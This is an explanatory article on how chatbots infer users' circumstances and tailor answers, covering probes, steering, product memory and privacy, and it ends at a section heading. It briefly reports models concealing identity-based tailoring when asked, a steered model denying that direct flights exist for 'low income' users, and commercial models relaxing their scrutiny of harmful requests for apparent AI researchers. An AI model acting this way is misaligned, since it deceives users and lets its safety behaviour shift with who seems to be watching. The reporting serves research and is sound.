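# Trust and transparency when AI systems infer a user's situation and tailor their answers

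## What it means for an AI system to model a user's situation

Tailoring, or personalisation, means changing an answer to fit what a system knows or guesses about the person asking. Librarians and doctors routinely tailor their answers, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now do too. The user usually doesn't see what the chatbot guessed or how much the guess affected the answer.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked a leading chatbot how someone can lose weight without joining a gym or paying for a diet plan. Its plan was sensible for a healthy adult and involved eating a little less, walking more, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every fortnight. The researchers then considered the same plan for an invented 17-year-old who has only recently regained weight after anorexia. For her, weighing, measuring and cutting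 calories can trigger a relapse. The answer advised anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only in its last line. A dietitian who knew about her anorexia would not have given her the plan.

In one study, a language model scored the safety of chatbots' health and money advice from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a user profile. For the most vulnerable users, the typical score fell from 5 to 3. Part of that drop comes from the scoring instructions, which allowed the scoring model to take off an extra point for users with many constraints, and no human experts checked the scores. Still, scores fell across all three chatbots and both subjects. Including up to five facts about the user in the question helped only a little.

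Evidence from real conversations also supports tailoring. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 health conversations, the user had already revealed something relevant in an earlier chat. Of the conversations that an AI judge rated low-risk in isolation, about one in four became high-risk when the judge was given that history. For instance, ChatGPT advised a user who had had surgery on the small intestine to do heavy compound exercises. These ratings measure risk, and nobody knows how many people were harmed. A user's history also can't help a chatbot that has no access to earlier chats. The case for tailoring is still serious, but so is the privacy concern that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella raise, because a system can protect people this way only by reading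 and keeping more of their private information.

### Terms

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful as a chatbot. It composes each answer from the text it is given, including some the user never sees. The operator, the company running the system, places a system prompt before the conversation, which contains instructions and can also include information about the user. In a five-day experiment with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, used system prompts to personalize a chatbot without retraining the network for each person. Some participants had a chatbot whose prompt included a summary of their answers to a survey, and others had one whose prompt included a summary of their conversations from previous days.

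A user model is whatever a system holds about the user that can affect its answers. Kass and Finin (1988), in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, began with a definition nearly as broad but worried that it let in everything, since even a compiler for the programming language FORTRAN embodies its designers' assumptions about who will use it. They narrowed it to knowledge that a system records explicitly in a separate module. For language models, that would leave out much of what matters, because a network can encode a guess about the user in its internal activity without anyone writing it down. Their starting definition also specified that the user model serves to improve the interaction. It is safer to drop that condition, because an operator may use the user model for other purposes.

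A user's situation means the circumstances that bear on a request, including the user's urgency, distress, expertise, money, health and age. A situational score is a number or label that a system assigns to one of these, such as "probably under 18" or "urgency 0.8". A preference weight is how much one quality of an answer, such as brevity or completeness, counts when the system chooses what to say. A system can score the person correctly and still give the wrong weight to a quality of the answer. For example, someone asking about a drug dose in a hurry probably wants a short reply, but not one that omits the warning about the maximum dose.

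Personalisation is explicit when users supply the information themselves, as when a nurse enters her profession in a settings box so that the chatbot will skip the basics. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use the term implicit personalisation for cases where a model infers the user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its response to that background. The cue might be a dialect or a first name, which the user did not offer as information about herself.

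### Memory and inference

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish memory from inference, which are easily confused. Memory consists of facts about a user that a chatbot extracts from conversations, stores and reuses later. An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond what the user said. Alice has not mentioned her job role, her relationship with her manager or her illness, but a language model that has learned a lot about workplaces can plausibly guess all three.

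The researchers describe the process as two hops, from message to fact and from fact to conclusion. In their example, a user editing a sick-leave note mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff that night. A system could store these facts as memories. On the second hop, the system concludes that she may have an ongoing health problem and may feel under pressure to work while ill. It gives the guess about pressure two situational scores, 78% for confidence and 84% for sensitivity, which is an estimate of how private or potentially damaging the conclusion is.

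Alice can check a memory against what she remembers typing. An inference is harder to check because it rests partly on what tends to be true of people who write such emails. Chatbot makers let users read and delete stored memories, but users mostly can't see inferences, so Alice may not know there is one to check. Some inferences are also much better supported than others. A promise to send work from a sickbed is at least some evidence of pressure. Deciding that Alice must be junior because she writes politely would be over-inference, which means stating things about a user based on a stereotype or no evidence.

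One caution about this work is that Monteiro and colleagues built their own software to draw the conclusions from exported ChatGPT histories. It demonstrates what a language model can infer, which may be more than ChatGPT had inferred or used when it answered. (Their 18 participants, as it happens, were on the whole more curious than upset.)

### From Grundy to chatbots

Computer scientists were modeling users well before chatbots became a concern. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) starts with a person who asks a librarian for books on China. The librarian needs to know whether the person is a small child, a prospective tourist or a scholar. Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels. It inferred most of its user model because, Rich argued, people find long questionnaires annoying and often describe themselves badly.

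Grundy asked new users for a few words about themselves. Certain words, and even a first name, triggered stereotypes, or sets of predicted traits. Each prediction had a value, usually on a scale from −5 to +5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. When stereotypes disagreed about a trait on that scale, Grundy averaged the values, weighted by confidence, and recorded which stereotypes had contributed. In Rich's sample session, a user called John describes himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and recommends a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turns it down, Grundy goes through its reasons one at a time, starting with the least certain, finds that it was wrong about his interest in religion, and corrects that entry.

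In a test with 23 people, users liked the look of 102 of Grundy's 141 tailored book suggestions (72%), against 54 of 114 random ones (47%). Grundy also chose which features of the book to mention in its tailored suggestions, whereas the random suggestions came with randomly chosen features, so some of the gain may have come from better descriptions rather than better books. Rich also reported errors in Grundy's inferences. For example, ten users fitted stereotypes that predicted an interest in conflicts between art and science, and nine of them had that interest. The tenth did not, despite fitting three of those stereotypes at once.

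Researchers had built about a dozen major user-modelling systems by 1988, according to Kobsa and Wahlster's *Preface* to a journal issue on the subject (1988). Most were dialogue programs. Kass and Finin sort what such programs needed to know about a user into goals, capabilities, attitudes and knowledge. When a traveller at a station information booth says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", the useful reply is the gate number, and a program has to work out the traveller's goal to give it. Cécile Paris's TAILOR adapted explanations to the user's expertise. It described an object to experts by its parts and to novices by how it works, a pattern Paris had found by comparing encyclopedias for adults and children.

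Advertising brought profiling to the general public, and the profiles served the seller. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how the American retailer Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. It also describes data brokers who sort people under labels such as "Rural everlasting", meaning older, less educated country people with little money.

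Earlier dialogue systems asked users about themselves, or extracted facts from the conversation and stored them separately. As Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts*, current language models infer users' characteristics from implicit cues without being asked to. They hold the result inside the network, where researchers need tools such as linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to find it. Grundy's designer could print out its whole user model, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

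### Six stages, and what can go wrong

Tailoring breaks down into six stages. For Alice's email they would run roughly as follows.

1. **Infer.** The system concludes that she may have a recurring illness.
2. **Store.** It keeps the conclusion, perhaps as a line in a memory file, perhaps only inside the network while the conversation lasts.
3. **Weight.** The possible illness counts for more or less against her plain request for a short email.
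4. **Answer.** The draft changes, say by offering a doctor's note.
5. **Disclose.** The system tells Alice that it tailored the draft, on what basis and with what effect. Often it does not.
6. **Correct.** Alice objects that it was only food poisoning, and later answers change to match, or fail to.

Grundy's code kept most of these steps separate. A language model can combine the first four while writing a reply, without producing a separate number for anyone to inspect. This is a large part of why the last two steps are difficult.

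People often object to tailoring for different reasons. The most obvious is error. Neplenbroek and colleagues show that Gemma 2, a small open model, treated a male user as a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design. Another objection is unequal treatment. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier findings that users whom a model took to be men got longer and more detailed answers than women did. A third objection is concealment. They also cite evidence that models did not admit to tailoring an answer to the user's identity when asked. A fourth is lack of control, where the user knows about the guess but can do nothing about it.

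The last worry is that a system's model of the user will be used against the user's interests. Akbulut and colleagues trace this worry to research on recommender systems and targeted advertising, where critics feared that personalised systems would shape people's preferences instead of serving them, or steer people away from their long-term good. Fixing the other problems does not reduce this one, because the better inference that corrects errors also makes a manipulative operator more effective.

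### Contextual integrity

If a chatbot works out that Alice is ill from what she typed, whether it has breached her privacy depends on what privacy means. If privacy means secrecy, she seems to have little to complain about, because she supplied the information herself. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed a different standard, under which privacy depends on whether information flows fit the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, illustrates this with medical records. Many patients would not mind their doctor passing their records to another doctor, but would mind a great deal if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

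In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes a flow of information using five parameters: its subject, sender, recipient, type, and transmission principle, or the terms on which it is shared (with consent, in confidence, for sale). Alice is both subject and sender, the operator is the recipient, the type is a request for help with wording, and the terms are that she gets her email written. If "possible chronic illness" then reaches an advertiser, the recipient, type, and terms have all changed, even though the conclusion came from her own words.

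Nissenbaum rejects the common reasoning among companies that whoever lawfully holds data may infer whatever they like from it. She argues that the norms protecting information about heart disease apply in full however someone obtained it, including by inferring it from step counts and body weight. She also suggests that the protection might extend to the data used for an inference, so that purchases of vitamins and toiletries deserve more care once they can reveal a pregnancy. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's records of ordinary requests may need the protection that people expect for medical notes.

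Nissenbaum's theory fits chatbots imperfectly because it starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, and people have barely had time to establish any for a single chat window that they use for health questions, work and private thoughts. She accepts that many new practices have no earlier counterpart, and she would judge those by directly weighing the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. That test makes it easy to defend a chatbot that takes account of a teenager's anorexia, known from one conversation, when it answers a question about dieting in another.

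The harder problem is that her five parameters describe information moving between parties, and tailoring may not involve any such movement. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for how information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition looks necessary for chatbots, because an operator could use the record of anorexia to withhold a calorie plan or to choose an ad for diet pills, and in both cases the record would never leave the operator's servers.

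## How a language model infers the user's circumstances

In a text conversation, a language model can infer things about the user only from words. Some of these are plain statements, such as "I'm 16" or "I've just lost my job". Others are unintended cues, which lead to implicit personalisation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) gives the examples of a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. Any of these can shift a model's later recommendations towards what people associate with a race or an age group. First names, dialect and topics can also shift a model's answers. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may answer in euros (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*).

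A language model learns to guess a user's circumstances during training, without being programmed to, because information about the writer makes text easier to predict. For example, a message that opens with a complaint about homework will probably continue differently from one that opens with a complaint about a pension.

Anyone can also ask a model directly to guess a writer's circumstances. Researchers call this attribute inference, and Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models are good at it. An attacker gives the model something the target has posted online and asks for the writer's age, location, income and so on. Safety training rarely prevents this, because the request looks harmless. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of open models (those whose weights anyone can download)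 at around 50%. This figure is only a rough guide because it averages over attributes that are easy to guess by chance, like gender, and ones that are much harder, like location. Rewording the post gives partial protection, but the attacker still gets a usable guess when an attribute has only two or three possible values. The researchers' stronger defence adds a string of characters to the post that makes the model refuse, which cuts accuracy below 5%. They could use it only on open models, because finding the right string requires the model's output probabilities.

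In ordinary chat, the user hasn't asked for a guess. To find out whether the network makes one anyway, researchers look inside it.

### Linear probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The activation of the last token in a conversation depends on all the text before it, so if the model estimates the user's age, the estimate should show up there.

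A linear probe looks for the guess with a simple formula:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the activation and θ is a list of weights of the same length. ⟨x, θ⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that total to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the user belongs to some group, such as children. Researchers train the probe by adjusting θ, without changing the language model, until p is high for conversations labelled "child" and low for the others. They keep the formula simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the user's age by itself from traces of the text, and researchers would then learn less about the network.

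Suppose each list had only two numbers, with x = (2, −1) and θ = (1.5, 0.5). Then ⟨x, θ⟩ = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and p is about 0.92.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. While the model composes its reply, the researcher replaces x with

x + N·v

where v is a direction, again a list of the same length, and N sets how hard to push. The probe's own weights can serve as v. In the toy example, taking v = θ and N = −2 turns x into (−1, −2), and the probe's estimate that the user is a child falls from 0.92 to 0.08. If the reply then changes to suit an adult, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

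Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both techniques to Llama-2-Chat-13B, and much of the later work borrows from their method. Because few real conversations come with records of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, they had language models play users with known attributes and generated 13,900 conversations. To get Llama's guess about an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activation at its end. Their probes identified the correct group 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

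They then steered the model towards different groups as it answered 30 questions per attribute, and the steering worked on 93 to 100% of them. One result was alarming. When they steered the model towards "low income", it denied that direct flights to Hawaii existed. Suggesting a cheaper route would have been ordinary tailoring. Here a guess about money changed a fact, and a user who got that answer would have had little reason to suspect why. (The team also built a dashboard that displays the probes' readings to users.)

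In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Wu and colleagues extended this to several open models. They used causal mediation analysis to test whether the user's traits affect the answer through an intermediate step, the network's internal estimate of those traits. To test how traits affect the estimate, they compared conversations with different kinds of users, and also deleted single words to see how far the probe's reading moved. To test how the estimate affects the answer, they kept the text fixed, edited the activations and compared the replies to 120 requests. Editing the estimate had the same effects as stating the information in the prompt. As they gradually raised the assumed socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items rose.

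The probes might have learned how language models imitate people, so Chen and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on Reddit comments by real people. The probes matched the writers' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. That's reassuring, but the test covered only gender, and only men and women. The team had dropped non-binary users because, among other problems, the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

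### When stereotypes override stated facts

A language model told to play a woman tends to portray a stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues pointed out that conversations generated this way make it impossible to separate the effect of what users say about themselves from the effect of stereotyped topics, so they built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user either states an identity at the start ("Hello I am a 16-year-old...") or gives none, then asks for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone and added a "no information" category for users who had said nothing about themselves.

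One study tested Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). When users didn't state their identity but discussed stereotypically Asian topics, a probe of Gemma's internal state classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models hardly ever disclosed the inference when asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?". But when the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture" after such a conversation, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

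Stating an identity made the probes' readings more accurate, but did not always prevent errors. When white users talked about things stereotypical of another race, the probe on Gemma detected that race more often than the stated one. The same happened with non-binary users who talked about stereotypically male or female things. Llama's probe matched stated identities most often, but it still showed the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

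As a remedy, the researchers steered the models back towards the group the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the model rated that group most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Steering too strongly degraded the answers until the model wrote only the group's name. The remedy also requires users to have said who they are. When they hadn't, the researchers tried steering towards "no information", but the answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Perhaps the probe had learned to recognise an introduction with no information in it, rather than a setting in the network that stops the model guessing.

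### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can succeed at predicting a user's traits from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. Activations reflect the words in a conversation, so a probe might predict that the user is a child from a mention of homework, while the model's answer depends only on the homework.

Yan and colleagues compared pairs of conversations that were identical apart from cues to race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. They measured how much the cues changed the network's activations and how much they changed the recommendations. For Black and child cues, which shifted recommendations on all five models, the two measures generally rose and fell together. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama. White cues produced no significant shift in recommendations on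 any model, and the correlation for those cues was weak.

The researchers then removed the direction associated with a cue. On Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction at the strongest setting cut the share of race-associated films by 13 percentage points when the conversation also contained age cues, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. Removing a cue's direction often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes backfired on Mistral. But removing the race direction in the same Qwen conversation also reduced the share of age-associated films. The researchers warn that removing age could take away answers suited to children.

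The cue changes the activations, which change the answer, but that doesn't establish that the network inferred an identity in between. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model followed the topic, without guessing the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the effect of an inferred identity from the effect of the topic. The difference hardly matters for some purposes, since the user gets the same films either way, but it matters for anyone who wants to show users what the system has assumed about them, because the system may not have assumed anything.

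Choi and colleagues judge a model's guess about a user by how the model acts on it. They continue the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and see which country the model picks. They call this the model's revealed belief. A good reading of the network should match the revealed belief, and editing the network to change the reading should also change the behaviour. A method can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, since a single middle layer was often enough for reading, but reliable steering required all the layers.

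They also trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations, and tested it on PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants had filled in a survey. Its answers matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the guess revealed by the chatbot's behaviour 73% of the time. The chatbot was often wrong about people, and a tool that reads its guess correctly will be wrong in the same cases. The 61% is far below the 89.5% on Reddit. The methods differ, but chat messages may also reveal less than Reddit comments do.

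In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes performed worse on real conversations than on prompts with explicit cues about the user. They trained the probes as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, on 15,000 prompts that each opened with such a cue. On similar prompts the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every group equal weight, however rare. On real conversations, which had no planted cues, they scored about 0.4. Probes trained on such conversations reached about 0.7.

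Some of that gap may come from scoring the probe against different targets. In the explicit prompts, the right answer was the planted cue, while in the other conversations it was the model's own answer to multiple-choice questions about the user. The label "natural" also fits those conversations loosely, since more than half were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain all of the drop from 0.98 to 0.4. A probe that recognises "I am a woman" may be of little use for understanding how the network handles users who never state their gender.

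Holmov and colleagues propose an alternative method that uses two frozen copies of the model. The first copy reads the conversation, and the second sees only a question about the user. The method learns to compress the first copy's activation into 128 numbers. Adding these to the second copy's activations lets it reproduce the model's usual answers. Steering through those numbers flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the user, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random push of the same strength. On Qwen3-8B, a random push flipped 27%, so without a random control, researchers could credit the chosen direction with changes that almost any disturbance would cause. On Llama, trying to change one attribute with this method also flipped answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average.

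The same work gives some idea of what a model infers about a user when it has little evidence. The average of the compressed user models, which the researchers treat as a "default user", was a European man with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and harmless intentions. Confidence was high only for the harmless intentions, and the other traits probably reflect the people in the conversations the researchers used.

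### Distress, expertise and other passing states

Most of this research covers demographics, which don't change during a conversation and often matter less to an answer than whether the user is frightened or knows the subject. There is less evidence on temporary states such as fear.

Emotion is the best-studied of the user's circumstances. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that simple probes can classify emotion from a model's activations with high accuracy, and that the emotion in a user's message stays readable for hundreds of tokens into the reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. It would need to do this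 to track a user's distress without confusing it with the tone of its own reply. These findings don't show how well a model can spot someone who is in serious trouble but writes calmly.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a way to compute a situational score for expertise directly from the model's activations. The researchers wrote a set of sentences that suggest an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set that suggest a beginner. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction e. The expertise score for new text is the component of its activation h along e, or ⟨h, e⟩/‖e‖, where ‖e‖ is the length of e. Their steering experiments suggest that this direction affects the model's estimate of the user's competence. But the direction comes from explicit statements about expertise,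 so the drop that Holmov and colleagues found could apply here too.

Simply asking a model to estimate the user's expertise works poorly. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports that models' estimates for the same question changed from one run to the next, and notes that anyone can paste a question full of jargon without understanding it. Its solution is a chatbot that asks the user instead. *ExPerT* (2026) uses keystroke behaviour along with the wording of the question to place users on a five-point scale from novice to expert. That may help with pasted questions, but it means collecting another kind of personal data.

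A model also needs to update its inferences about a user's temporary circumstances. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes age probes on Llama 3.2 3B in conversations where one user takes over from another of a different age. The age indicated by the probe changed within one or two turns, or immediately if the new user announced the switch. However, the model was poor at acknowledging the new age or acting on it, so even an up-to-date guess may not affect the answer. Similar work on urgency is harder to find, although how urgent a situation is would be among the first things a pharmacist or an emergency operator would want to know.

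### Writing the guesses down

A system can also infer the user's situation explicitly, by having a language model write its conclusions as sentences. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this from screenshots, notifications and emails.

1. **Observe.** The system turns what is on the screen into text.
2. **Audit.** A language model checks whether the user would expect the system to record this, using questions drawn from Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, and blocks things like bank passwords.
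3. **Propose.** A language model writes statements about the user, with its reasons and a confidence for each. A wedding invitation on the screen yields "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0, and a guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit with confidence 0.4.
4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for older statements on the same subject.
5. **Revise.** A language model rewrites the statements in the light of the new evidence and raises or lowers their confidence.

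Older statements count for less. The retrieval step multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is its age in days and α is a decay rate that the language model chooses for that statement. The fact that someone is a PhD student should fade slowly, and the fact that they're fixing a particular bug should fade fast. (The paper's example has these the wrong way round: it gives the PhD the higher α, which in this formula makes it fade faster.)

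Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76% of its statements correct. They checked its confidence numbers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct statement counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version without the retrieval step (lower is better), and the researchers call it well calibrated. I am more cautious, because a system that attached 76% confidence to every statement would have scored about 0.18. The numbers were more useful at the top of the scale, where participants judged a statement correct every time the system gave it maximum confidence.

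Errors could also come from outside sources, as when one participant's user model picked up interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. The language model writes these confidence scores itself when the system prompts it for a number from 1 to 10. Shaikh and colleagues chose this method over reading the model's internal probabilities, which tend to be overconfident. The 78% in the sick-leave example is also a score the model wrote, because Monteiro and colleagues adapted the same pipeline.

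The advantage of written statements over activations is that users can read, edit and delete them. But the statements don't replace the guesses inside the network. A chatbot given a list of statements about Alice still processes her wording and choice of topics, and may respond to cues that aren't on the list.

### Closed models

Probing and steering require access to a network's activations. Anthropic can examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way because it runs the model, while outside researchers who use a commercial chatbot see only the text it returns. They can still vary what the model is likely to infer about the user and compare the answers. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan et al., 2026) found that commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. For example, they may be less suspicious of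 potentially harmful requests. Such tests show that the user's apparent identity made a difference, but not what else the network had inferred or how strongly.

Most of the evidence from inside networks therefore comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, although Choi and colleagues also used one with 70 billion. Some evidence suggests that different models represent users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues transferred guesses about users from one open model to another, after rotating the compressed user models to align them. Where the two models had disagreed about the user, the receiving model adopted the transferred guess 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 30% with a random rotation. All three models in that test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the similarity extends to the much larger chatbots that most people use.

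## What chatbots record and score about users, and how accurate it is

A guess about a user in a network's activations does not outlast the conversation unless it is recorded. Chatbot companies now record a lot about their users, and outsiders can study these records because users can request a copy.

### How product memory works

Chatting with a language model almost never changes the model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that the application around the model instead saves notes and gives them back to the same model later.

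1. **Trigger.** The user asks the chatbot to remember something, or the system picks out a detail that looks useful.
2. **Summarise.** A language model condenses the detail into a sentence or works it into a longer profile. Ideally it also updates older notes that the new one contradicts.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user sends a later message, the application adds relevant notes to the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. To find them it may compare embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

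Someone who asks for dinner ideas may get gluten-free ones because of an allergy she mentioned months ago. Loomba and Leong also describe a case where the same user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly infers that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. Once the system saves that inference, the mistake can affect every later recommendation.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

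OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice, according to its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. The original system, from April 2024, wrote separate notes during a conversation and depended on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes went stale, so ChatGPT might still treat the trip as upcoming in August. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and writes up what seems useful without being asked. The June 2026 version can work without the old list of notes. It also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

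According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a smaller update on 15 January 2026 made ChatGPT more reliable at finding specific details in paying users' past chats when they asked for them, and ChatGPT began to show each chat it had used as a source that the user could open. The entry doesn't cover what ChatGPT saves. In May, OpenAI introduced a wider list of sources on all consumer plans, which includes past chats, saved memories and custom instructions (the user's standing directions to ChatGPT).

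By late October, ChatGPT's memory could also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and country. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources for an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

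The same notes can help select ads. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads with American adults on its Free and Go plans. It matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user has left ad personalisation on, to past chats and memories. OpenAI says advertisers never see the chats and ads don't affect the answers. Datta's extra parameter is meant to capture this kind of change in how information is used.

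OpenAI tests how well ChatGPT uses what users have told it. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, between the 2025 and 2026 systems, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. On the last measure, about one answer in four from the 2026 system was still out of date or otherwise wrong. A system could score well on all three and still draw conclusions it shouldn't, because the tests measure the use of true information and don't check for invented information.

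Anthropic has taken Claude in roughly the opposite direction. Its older system rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, while the current one writes and updates separate entries during the chat, according to the website mythos.one. Users can also tell Claude what to remember, and Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* suggests phrases like "remember that I work in higher education". Each project has its own memory. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, Claude leaves out incognito chats when it searches earlier conversations.

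The two companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that lets Claude remember sensitive topics, with a notice each time it saves something about one. Even with the setting on, Claude does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. OpenAI warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory, and advises them to use a temporary chat without personalisation if they don't want that.

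Google's Gemini also has a memory, and Google added temporary chats to it in 2025, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies ChatGPT and is the first to examine what a chatbot's memory contains for a group of real users.

### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contained

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, an online panel. The participants requested their data from OpenAI, a right under European law, and donated it to the researchers. Most lived in the United States or western Europe, and 58 were men. In the exported chats, an internal tool called "bio" leaves a marker whenever ChatGPT updates its memory. The researchers traced each marker to the message that triggered the update. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants. In conversations that produced any entries, about one message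 in eleven triggered one.

ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without being asked. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This search misses requests phrased in other ways, such as "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The words they list are also English, while 30 of the 65 participants wrote mostly in other languages, so a request in Italian could have been counted as unprompted. But the general finding probably holds, because the search would have to have missed more than 900 requests for users to have started even half of the entries. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT acted against anyone's wishes, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request.

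The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check each entry for personal data, using definitions from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of entries. In 7% it found special-category data, the law's term for especially sensitive information such as health or religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry with special-category data, and 35% had at least one with information about their health.

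Both percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. A modest number of false alarms would also change the 7% figure considerably, because the category is so rare. GPT-4o also seems to have applied a narrow definition of "personal data". The GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include nearly every note in someone's account.

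Even so, the 7% is awkward for OpenAI, which in January 2026 still told users on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless they asked it to. The current page omits this assurance.

Dash and colleagues also looked for psychological content, using categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They found some in 52% of entries, and GPT-4o's labels for this content matched the human labels 93% of the time. Some entries are intimate, such as one recording a user's fear of failure, particularly over career decisions, and another noting that a user relies on ChatGPT for advice because they lack money and have limited access to doctors. But the category also includes entries about a user who hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and another who compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Nearly three-quarters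 of the psychological entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals.

Emotions appeared in only 14% of the psychological entries, which fits OpenAI's policy of saving lasting details over short-lived ones. Saved notes will therefore seldom help ChatGPT recognise that someone is frightened or in a hurry today. It has to infer that from the current conversation.

### How well the notes match the chats

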